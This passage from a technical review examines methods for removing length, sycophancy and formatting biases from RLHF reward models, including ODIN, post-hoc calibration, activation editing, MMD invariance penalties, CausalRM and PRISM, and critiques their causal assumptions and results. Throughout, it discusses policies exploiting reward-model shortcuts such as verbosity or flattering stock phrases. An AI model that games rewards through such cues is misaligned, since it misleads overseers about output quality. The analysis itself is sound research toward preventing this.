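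**The features don't meet the backdoor criterion.** The treatment in the graph is the solution, and the process reward model computes the features from it. This makes them descendants of the treatment, which the criterion's first condition forbids. Overlap also fails, because a given solution always produces the same feature values, so no data can show how annotators would label it with different ones. Gui and Veitch described the same overlap problem for adjusting on a full text.

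Song and colleagues get their missing scores by editing the process reward model's activations. This is a legitimate experiment on the model, but it measures how the model would score an altered internal state, not how an annotator would label the solution. The measured effect is closer to a controlled direct effect, with some internal features held at fixed values.

The averaging also matters less than the formula suggests. Suppose the score is a sum a(x) + b(z), where x is the rest of the solution and z is the selected feature. The corrected score is then

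a(x) + Σ_z b(z) · P(z).

The second term is the same for every solution, so freezing the feature at any single value would produce the same ranking. The weights P(z) affect the ranking only if the feature interacts with the rest of the solution.

It is also doubtful that the features are confounders in some looser sense. The t-test compares wrong, high-scoring steps with a group that includes correct ones, so it can pick out features of hard topics, where errors of every kind are more common. A better test would compare wrong steps that scored high with wrong steps that scored low.

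Annotators' taste is unlikely to explain the result for Math-Shepherd, one of the two process reward models. Its training labels came from an automated procedure that judges a step by its potential to lead to the correct answer, so a preference about style probably had little influence on them. Yet the correction produced an average gain on MATH of 3.4 points with Math-Shepherd, compared with 2.3 with the other model. The experiments therefore provide better evidence that the intervention works than that confounding is the reason it works.

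This uncertainty about how to classify surface features is not unusual. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, sums over them in a backdoor formula, which is meant for confounders, but later calls them a "spurious mediator" between the response and its score.

### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The treatment is which model wrote the answers, and part of its effect on the judge comes through their length. The researchers want to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

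They estimate it with a regression in which the log-odds of beating the baseline are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term compares the tested model m with the baseline b. The second is the effect of the length difference Δ, which is divided by its standard deviation s. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction x. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the second term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

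The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the comparison covered only 38 models, and chance could plausibly account for the gain (p = 0.07).

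The result is a true direct effect only if the regression includes everything that influences both length and the judge's choice. The regression includes the model and the instruction but not the content of each answer. If a model's more complete answers are also its longer ones, the regression attributes the effect of completeness to length, and setting the length term to zero removes that effect. The request for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14.3 points but its corrected win rate by only 1.6. The human judges in the study by Hu and colleagues also preferred detailed answers, so some of the 12.7 points removed by the correction probably reflected better answers.

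Poor overlap causes a different problem. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the resulting data, short answers nearly always lose, and the regression attributes the losses to their length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers separately, is closer in form to the backdoor sum but did far worse. The same truncation raised its win rate by 40.8 points, because one of the two groups can be very small.

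*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where there is none.

### Removing the correlation with length

A reward model's scores need to be corrected for each response, not only on average for a model. The crudest method is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per character. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the scores themselves to estimate how much to subtract. It assumes that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To find the bias at 300 words, for example, it fits a regression to the rewards of responses close to that length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and then subtracts the result.

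This adjustment takes 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor and needs no retraining. But it doesn't hold quality fixed. It assumes true quality has no average relationship with length, so any relationship between reward and length must be bias.

The example of the strong and weak models shows what happens when this is false. Suppose a reward model scores every answer at its writer's true approval rate and ignores length. The correction then subtracts the average reward for long answers from each long answer's score, and the average for short answers from each short answer's score.

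| Answer | Original reward | Average for that length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, long | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Strong model, short | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Weak model, long | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.32 |
| Weak model, short | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |

The original reward had no length bias, but the corrected one penalizes length. The strong model's long answers scored 0.40 higher than the weak model's short ones before the correction, and only 0.16 higher after it. Backdoor adjustment would not have changed these rewards, because it compares answers from the same model.

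The correction still helped most of the reward models Huang and colleagues tested. Across 33 of them, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best version, which applies a length penalty first, raised the average score on RewardBench by 3.11 points. The method also works for other measurable cues. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised the score by 1.86 points.

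Huang and colleagues then used corrected rewards to choose the training examples for two language models. Compared with training on uncorrected rewards, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for one model and 7 for the other. However, that measure, like the correction, discounts whatever accompanies length, so it can't show whether the correction removed too much. The models' scores on eight ordinary benchmarks also fell less than those of models trained on uncorrected rewards, which is more independent evidence for the correction.

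**ODIN** removes the correlation during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, or heads, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels. Three further terms in the loss separate them:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) + |W_Q · W_L|.

Here ρ is the linear correlation within a batch of training examples, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. Training pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with length, the length score toward perfect correlation with length, and the two sets of weights toward independence. Developers discard the length head before they train a policy.

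The resulting quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length and agreed with 69.2% of held-out labels, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. When average response lengths were similar, both GPT-4 and eight college students preferred responses from policies trained with ODIN.

A score can still depend on length when its correlation with length is near zero. ODIN agreed with the annotators in 82.4% of the test pairs where they had chosen the longer response, but in only 45.4% of those where they had chosen the shorter one, so it picked the longer response in the other 54.6%. Since the annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that ODIN picked it in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model.

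One reason could be that the training terms pool responses to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the pool and still be higher for the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Some of those longer responses may also have been better.

Another possible reason is that the relationship between length and reward is curved. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that reward rises steeply with length among short responses, then levels off and sometimes falls. A curve that rises and then falls can have a linear correlation of zero. Their method trains a small network to learn the shape of the curve, then trains the reward model so that its rewards are uncorrelated with that network's predictions.

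### Editing the reward model's activations

The correction in *One Bias After Another* starts from a controlled comparison rather than a correlation. The researchers took the concise and verbose correct answers from their math audit, averaged the reward model's final-layer activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p in the space of activations that represents verbosity. For each new response with activations h, they remove the part of h that lies along this direction:

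h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The reward model then computes its score from h_new. The question and the correctness of the answer are the same in both groups, so the direction shouldn't reflect a difference between strong and weak writers.

This correction can lower or raise the correlation between reward and length. On RewardBench 2, it lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which favors long answers, and raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized verbose answers in the math audit. A method that aims for zero correlation would have lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B too, making that model's bias worse. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

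The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging. After the researchers removed a direction for hedging, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked incorrectly. The reward models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the blanket penalty had hidden.

The direction still contains whatever else the verbose rewrites added, such as extra explanation. Such material may add little to a correct math answer but a good deal to a response to an open question. The researchers built new directions from AlpacaEval answers for tests on AlpacaEval's more varied prompts.

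*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons in the reward model. The researchers measured five cues, including length and bold text, in 500 examples and found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each cue. They set these neurons to their median values when the model scores a new response.

They describe the result as a controlled direct effect, with the response as the treatment and the neurons as the mediator. This fits the edit because the neurons lie between the text and the score. But the method holds the neurons fixed rather than the cue itself. A neuron whose activity rises with length may also respond to detail or completeness, and other neurons may still carry information about length.

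The researchers used RM-Bench to compare their method with two others, a length penalty and Huang and colleagues' regression. The more elaborate response is the better one in the benchmark's Easy pairs and the worse one in its Hard pairs. If the pairs are otherwise comparable, a reward model that ignores style should be about equally accurate on both.

| Correction | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard |
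|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron editing | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The regression comes close to this ideal for GRM, a small reward model with 2 billion parameters. For the larger FsfairX it overshoots, and the model then does much worse when the better response is the more elaborate one. FsfairX's overall accuracy on RM-Bench is 71.3% both before and after the regression, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the reversal.

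Neuron editing avoids this damage mainly by changing very little. It altered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and under 0.1% in FsfairX. When FsfairX labeled new training pairs, it preferred the longer response 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after. Policies trained on the edited model's labels had length-controlled win rates about 2 points higher. A weaker preference for length can't explain that gain, so the gain may come from the edits to other neurons or from chance.

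### When length carries information

All of these corrections can remove reward that a response earned by being more informative. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each useful fact and nothing for length. Most answers in the data use 50 words per fact, so the average reward is 3 for 150-word answers and 6 for 300-word answers. After subtracting these averages, an answer with six facts in 300 words and an answer with three facts in 150 words both score 0, while an answer with three facts padded to 300 words scores −3. The padded answer should rank below the six-fact answer, but the six-fact answer no longer outscores the 150-word answer, which has half as many facts.

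*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens in practice because prompts differ in how long an answer they need. A request to explain a topic to a five-year-old may need a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic taste spicy may not. The paper calls the first kind of prompt length-sensitive and the second length-neutral.

Their method keeps ODIN's two scores and adds a third head that reads only the prompt. This head decides how much length should count:

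reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

They trained reward models on WebGPT and measured how often each disagreed with the human label. Data balancing, one of the methods they compared, changes the training set to remove the link with length.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
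| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Data balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

ODIN and data balancing more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy. The adaptive method increased those errors by less and had the highest accuracy.

This is weaker evidence of lost information than it looks. Bu and colleagues grouped the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so the length-sensitive group apparently consists of pairs in which the longer response won. Any reward model that stops favoring length will make more errors on those pairs, even if the annotators chose the responses only because they were longer.

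Zhao and colleagues see the same pattern with their own correction but draw the opposite conclusion, which also fits the numbers. They argue that lower accuracy on pairs won by the longer response shows that the reward model has stopped using length as a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would score 100% on those pairs.

The trained policies provide somewhat better evidence. Bu and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The ODIN policy won 26% of the comparisons and lost 40% on length-sensitive prompts, but won 30% and lost 22% on length-neutral ones. GPT-4o may favor longer responses, and the ODIN policy's were shorter on average (206 tokens compared with 261), but a uniform preference for length would have hurt the policy on both kinds of prompt. The adaptive policy, whose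 responses averaged 228 tokens, won more often than it lost on both kinds.

So there is reasonable evidence that a uniform correction for length removes some useful information, and that the right correction depends on the prompt. But the adaptive method doesn't fully solve the problem, because it learns each prompt's weight from the same preference labels. If annotators like long answers to legal questions because the answers look thorough, the method will learn to reward length there, just as it would if those answers were more useful.

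Sycophancy is even harder to correct this way. *One Bias After Another* tried to remove a direction for agreement with the user, as it had for verbosity, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

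## Training the reward model to ignore the cue

Most of the corrections so far act on a reward model that has already learned to use the cue. Developers can also intervene during training by adding a loss term that penalizes dependence on the cue. ODIN penalizes linear correlation, while more general methods first define what it means for a score to ignore a cue. The right penalty depends on how the cue became linked to the label, and the wrong one can introduce a new bias.

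### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supply the definition that most later work uses. Let X be a text, Z the cue, and X(z) the text that would have existed if the cue had been z and everything else had been the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

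This formalizes a common stress test. For example, a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks that a model's estimate of the reviewer's sentiment stays the same. For a reward model, X is the prompt and response, and the score must not change when only the cue changes.

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into parts to work out what an invariant model may use. Such a model can use only the part that the cue doesn't affect, which we can call the core. The cue affects the rest, some of which matters to the label and some of which doesn't.

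Counterfactual invariance excludes some useful information. In one of their examples, an enthusiastic customer writes a longer and more detailed product review, and more readers vote it helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail. Similarly, a reward model invariant to length can't give a longer answer about a medicine credit for listing three more side effects. Counterfactual invariance is therefore a sensible goal when length sways annotators directly or merely accompanies quality, but not when the added length provides useful information.

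### Two signatures of an invariant score

Training can't enforce the definition directly, because the dataset contains each response in only one version. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues gets around this by deriving statistical patterns that every invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on the causal structure:

- **The text causes the label, and a common cause links cue and label.** The score is independent of the cue. Long and short responses have the same distribution of scores.
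- **The label causes the text.** The score is independent of the cue given the label. Long and short responses have the same distribution of scores among the chosen responses, and again among the rejected ones.
- **The text causes the label, and selection alone links cue and label.** The score is again independent of the cue given the label, provided that the association is "purely spurious", which means that the parts of the text the cue affects tell us nothing more about the label once we know the core and the cue.

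The proof consists of following paths through the causal graph. With a common cause, the path from the core to the cue is

core → label ← common cause → cue.

The label is a collider on this path, so the core and the cue are independent until someone compares only responses with the same label. If the label causes the text, the path is core ← label, followed by whatever links the label to the cue, and holding the label fixed blocks it. With selection, the path is

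core → label → entry into the dataset ← cue.

Every example has passed the filter, which opens the path at "entry", but holding the label fixed closes it again. An invariant score depends only on the core, so it has the same independences.

Preference data usually belong to the first or third case, since annotators read the responses before they choose. Which of the two applies matters in practice. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to good responses and 0 to poor ones regardless of length, so it is perfectly invariant. We can check both patterns on two small datasets.

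In the confounded dataset, half of the annotators are lenient and half are strict. The lenient annotators ask for long responses and approve all of them, while the strict ones ask for short responses and approve only the good ones. Half of the long responses and half of the short ones are good. In the selected dataset, annotators approve exactly the good responses, but a filter then removes many of the approved short responses and rejected long ones. After filtering, 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones are good.

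| Responses | Average score, confounded dataset | Average score, selected dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All long | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All short | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Approved long | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Approved short | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A marginal penalty compares all long responses with all short ones. It does not change this reward model on the confounded data, but on the selected data it would lower the scores of long responses until the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 closed, creating a bias against length. A conditional penalty compares long and short responses with the same label. It is harmless on the selected data, but on the confounded data it would raise the scores of approved long responses relative to approved short ones, creating the length bias it is meant to prevent.

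Developers can't avoid the choice by imposing both conditions. When there are two possible labels, a score can satisfy both only if either the cue or the score is unrelated to the label. Fairness researchers face the same conflict and call the marginal condition demographic parity and the conditional one equalized odds.

An invariant reward model must satisfy the correct signature, but satisfying it does not guarantee invariance. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. First, the signatures constrain whole distributions, while invariance must hold for each individual text. A reward model could add a point for length on cooking questions and subtract one on travel questions, and long and short responses might still have the same distribution of scores overall. Second, something the graph leaves out can mask an effect of the cue. If the long responses in a dataset happen to be one point worse,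 a reward model that adds one point for length will show no difference between long and short responses.

Veitch and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs assume nothing besides the label links the core to the cue. If a common cause links them, the penalty removes more information than it should. This matters for reward models because a strong model that writes longer and more accurate answers is such a cause. In the earlier example, annotators approved 72% of the long answers and 48% of the short ones without caring about length. A score that predicted approval accurately would show the same gap, and a marginal penalty would shrink it, doing the same damage as subtracting the average reward for each length. The theorem therefore covers confounding between the cue and the label, but the best-documented confounding in preference data is between the cue and the core.

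Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a small language model. In one test they added a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" as the cue, and linked it to the star rating. A customer's rating affects the text of the review, so the conditional penalty is the right one under the theorem. Switching the suffix changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews with that penalty, compared with 2.8% with the best marginal penalty.

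They also used a natural cue, the review's sentiment, and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap, whether the label was readers' votes on helpfulness or the product category. For product category, which affects the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

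### Comparing distributions of scores

Both penalties need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It looks for the smooth function whose average differs most between two groups, within a limited class of functions. In practice one can calculate it from similarities between pairs of scores:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b),

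where a and a′ are scores from the first group, b and b′ are scores from the second, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for distant ones.

Suppose every short response scores 5, while half of the long ones score 0 and half score 10. Both groups average 5, so the correlation between score and length is zero and a penalty like ODIN's has nothing to correct. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/25), the average of k is 1 within the short group, 0.51 within the long group and 0.37 across the two, so MMD² is 1 + 0.51 − 2(0.37) = 0.77. With a suitable k, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

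Wang and colleagues, whose test used the phrase "Yes, you are right", brought this penalty to reward models. Length takes too many values to compare each with every other, so they sort responses into bins by length and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

The experiments used 10, 20 and 30 bins. Twenty bins give 190 pairs to compare. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy on the labels and equal distributions across bins.

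The marginal version follows from their causal graph. The graph has a direct arrow from the cue to the label, but the label is still a collider, so the core remains independent of the cue. They also tested a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They justified it on practical grounds, arguing that developers mostly care about a policy's ability to produce the chosen kind of response.

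### Sycophancy, and what the theorem predicts

For the sycophancy test, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples in which the user suggests an answer but sounds unsure. They put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and at the start of the rejected one with 20% probability. They then trained a policy on each reward model, sampled 50 responses to each test prompt, and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

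| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Theorem 3.2 predicts this ranking, though Wang and colleagues don't connect the two. In these data, the labels existed before the phrase was added and determined where it went, so given the label, the phrase is independent of the rest of the response. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% are chosen ones, compared with 20% of those without it. A reward model that scored every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0 would therefore average 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. The marginal penalty penalizes that gap even though the phrase has no effect on the scores, while the conditional penalty is zero.

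This result comes from one comparison on one artificial dataset and may not carry over to real sycophancy. If annotators choose flattering responses because they enjoy the flattery, the cue affects the label and the marginal penalty is appropriate. Flattering responses could then be chosen despite lower quality, so among chosen responses, the flattering ones would be worse on average. A conditional penalty would raise their scores to match those of the other chosen responses.

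The counting rule also makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, the three percentages would mean that it appears in 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of all responses. The true rates could be much lower if prompts differ, since a policy might always use the phrase on a fifth of them and never on the others. We therefore can't tell from the published percentages whether the policy has nearly stopped using the phrase or uses it almost as often as before.

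The user's suggested answer is also always correct in these prompts, so "Yes, you are right" is a verbal habit that never endorses a false claim. The experiment shows that an invariance penalty can weaken a reward model's reliance on a fixed phrase, which is easier than teaching it when agreement is appropriate.

### Length, concepts and demographic groups

The length experiment used preference data from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies on reward models with different penalty settings and compared them with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a length penalty. At similar lengths, the policies from the penalized reward models tended to win more often against the starting model. When the penalized reward models ranked 50 responses to the same prompt, a larger λ moved shorter responses toward the top. Wang and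 colleagues interpret this as less length bias. The penalty does change the ranking in the intended direction, but it could also overcorrect and make a reward model favor short responses.

To test concept bias, they used reviews in which a concept was correlated with the reviewer's verdict. For example, of the positive Yelp restaurant reviews, they kept only those that mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The policy had to classify each review as positive or negative. The table averages the results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the concept shifts the predictions.

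| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy, bias | Marginal: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty left the least bias on all three datasets, but on the IMDB movie reviews it cut accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%. Guessing would score about 50% if the two labels were equally common, so the bias may be low partly because the classifier no longer uses the review. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work.

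The gap in accuracy probably comes from how strongly each penalty disturbed training. Theorem 3.2 doesn't explain it. The cue is a concept in the review, which is part of the prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses always share it. The cue is therefore unrelated to the preference label, and a reward model that scored every correct classification 1 and every wrong one 0 would satisfy both conditions.

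In the last experiment, on discrimination, Wang and colleagues sorted 35,567 examples from hh-rlhf that mention age, gender or race into 60 demographic bins. They measured how much a person's demographic group affected the policy's yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. Some individual effects increased, however. When only a name hinted at the person's gender, the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. When the question stated the person's age, both penalties raised the effect of age from 0.007 to 0.018, which is still small.

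Real annotators labeled these examples after reading them, so the marginal penalty's lead is what the theorem would suggest. But the comparison is a weak test because demographic terms often appear in the prompt, which both responses share.

All of these penalties also pool responses to different prompts, even though rewards aren't comparable across prompts. If one bin contains mostly coding questions and another mostly small talk, the penalty pushes the two bins' scores together when they needn't match.

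### Separating the representation

To use the MMD penalty, someone has to name the cue and measure it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, encodes the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response as two lists of numbers. A causal code of 128 numbers is meant to contain what matters to the reward, and a non-causal code of 512 numbers is meant to contain everything else, such as length and stock phrases. The reward depends only on the causal code.

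The loss combines several terms that shape the two codes. One is the usual preference loss on the reward. Another requires the two codes together to reconstruct the original representation, so information left out of one code must be kept in the other. An information bottleneck limits how much information each code can carry. Finally, an adversarial head is trained to predict the preference label from the non-causal code, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

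The tests used ordinary preference data and data with a planted phrase. To plant the phrase, Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in hh-rlhf. In the test pairs, they added it to 30% of both the chosen and the rejected responses. They call this a test of sycophancy, though the phrase neither agrees with the user nor flatters them. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher.

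| Reward model | hh-rlhf | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Information bottleneck alone | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| MMD penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

Without the planted phrase, the ordinary reward model scored 70.6% on hh-rlhf and CausalRM scored 72.3%. The phrase therefore lowered the ordinary model's score by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

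CausalRM's loss doesn't obviously explain why it does so well. The adversarial head removes whatever predicts the label from the non-causal code. In these data the phrase predicts the label, so the adversarial head pushes it out of the code that is supposed to hold it, while the preference loss favors putting it in the causal code. No term in the loss identifies the phrase as unwanted, so a reward model that used it could satisfy every part of the objective.

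The bottleneck probably explains much of the benefit. It penalizes the reward model for encoding information, which may discourage it from relying on redundant features. On hh-rlhf, CausalRM scored 11.4 points higher than the ordinary model, and a single bottleneck, with no division into causal and non-causal codes, achieved 7.6 points of that gain. When Yang and colleagues removed the information limits from CausalRM, its accuracy fell to 46.0%. Removing the adversarial head lowered the full model's accuracy by only 3.3 points.

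The length test grouped the chosen solutions to math problems by length and compared the average normalized reward of each group. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. This measures the association between reward and length among chosen responses, but not how the reward would change if someone lengthened a solution.

In a better experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the correct final answer in a math solution with a wrong one and changed nothing else. CausalRM lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds to whether the final answer is correct. A matching test that changed only the length would have shown whether it also ignores length.

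Yang and colleagues also prove that their approach can recover the factors relevant to the reward, up to an invertible transformation. The theorem requires data from several environments, such as different datasets, in which the unwanted factors vary and the relevant ones keep the same relationship to the reward. The causal code must also have the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM trains on one dataset and has no term that compares environments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model has recovered the relevant factors.

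### Several cues at once

Policies can exploit more than one cue, so Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize several together. Their method, PRISM, first measures each cue. Simple rules calculate length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as tone and sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is then

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ (correlation of reward with cue j)².

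K measures how similar the two responses are in their cues. It is a weighted average of exp(−(difference in cue j)²/ω_j²) over the cues, so it is 1 when the responses match on every cue and close to 0 when they differ greatly.

Subtracting λ₁K makes a pair with matching cues need a larger lead in reward to reach the same loss. This gives more influence in training to pairs in which the cues can't explain the choice, which resembles the backdoor method of comparing like with like. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, which limits the increase in any pair's influence to about 11%. K also has the same value whichever response is longer, so it can't directly discourage a preference for length. The second term does that, extending ODIN's idea to a list of cues.

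The theory behind K treats changes such as lengthening a response as a mathematical group, in which every change has an exact inverse. A score that averages over the whole group can't depend on the change. Image rotations have exact inverses, but text edits generally don't, because shortening an answer deletes information and lengthening it again won't restore the same sentences. Ye and colleagues prove an error bound for the idealized version, so it gives little assurance about real edits.

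PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model and 87.0% for the best competing method tested. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the runner-up, and its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

PRISM still favors the more elaborate response when it compares two responses to the same prompt. On RM-Bench, it chose correctly in 90.6% of the Easy pairs, where the more elaborate response is better, but in only 46.9% of the Hard pairs, where it is worse. ODIN had the same problem with length.

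Another concern is that the features GPT-4o rates for PRISM include creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is most of what the reward should track, so removing its correlation with rated helpfulness makes sense only if the rating is worthless. The method will suppress any feature on the list, so the quality of the result depends on a separate judgment about which features belong there. Ye and colleagues note that the method needs prior knowledge of the shortcuts.

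### When theory guarantees the right factors

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, ask when data are enough to recover the unbiased factors behind a text. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response, and that the text determines their values exactly. Some of these variables depend on the cue. The goal is to recover the variables that are independent of the cue, up to an invertible transformation, and train the reward model only on them.

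The first theorem applies when the dataset records the cue, or a stand-in for it. Recovery is possible if the probability of any event involving the spurious variables differs between at least two values of the cue. Two cue values can be enough, whereas an earlier theorem needed 2n + 1 values for n spurious variables, or 11 for five.

One method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few variables and then reconstructs the text from them. A penalty makes one group of these variables independent of the cue, and a second network learns to predict the reward from that group.

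The value of the guarantee depends on the definition of "bias-free", which here means independent of the cue. If stronger models write longer and more accurate answers, accuracy depends statistically on length. Under the theorem, accuracy, or whatever part of it goes with length, then counts as spurious and never reaches the reward model. The marginal penalty has the same weakness, but here there is also a proof that the method removes the information.

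The second theorem uses differences between annotators, so nobody has to name the cue. Suppose one annotator's judgments depend on accuracy, clarity and length, and another's on accuracy, clarity and bold text. The shared factors are accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues show that the shared factors can be recovered if, among other conditions, each annotator's reward is a linear function of the hidden variables and the annotators' weights vary enough. The shared factors are the unbiased ones only if every annotator cares about all of the unbiased factors and no unwanted factor affects every annotator.

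That last condition requires an annotator who is indifferent to the cue. An annotator who dislikes long responses depends on length just as much as one who likes them. On Arena, an estimated 42% of users prefer a response without a table, but this disagreement doesn't satisfy the condition, because tables matter to people on both sides. The theorem also requires knowing which annotator gave each label. If everyone enjoys flattery at least a little, flattery counts as a shared human value and stays in the reward. Ng and colleagues test only the case where the cue is known.

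### Using changes between environments

Invariant risk minimization, a 2019 method for finding stable factors, requires data from several environments. It searches for a representation on which the same predictor is best in all of them. If the link between a cue and the label is strong in one environment and weak in another, no single weight on the cue is best in both, which favors a representation that leaves the cue out. The method of Veitch and colleagues needs only one environment, but it requires a measurement of the cue.

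Preference datasets differ in how strongly length predicts the label, which is the kind of variation the method needs. The longer response wins 55.7% of the time in WebGPT and 63.1% in the synthetic dialogues that Singhal and colleagues studied. If a reward model used only which response is longer, the best-fitting reward for being longer would be 0.23 in WebGPT and 0.54 in the synthetic dialogues.

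The method requires the relationship between quality and the label to be identical in each environment, but these datasets differ in their questions, annotators and instructions as well as in length. Annotators of technical answers may care more about correctness than people judging a dialogue do. If so, the weight on correctness also varies between datasets, and the method may drop correctness along with length.

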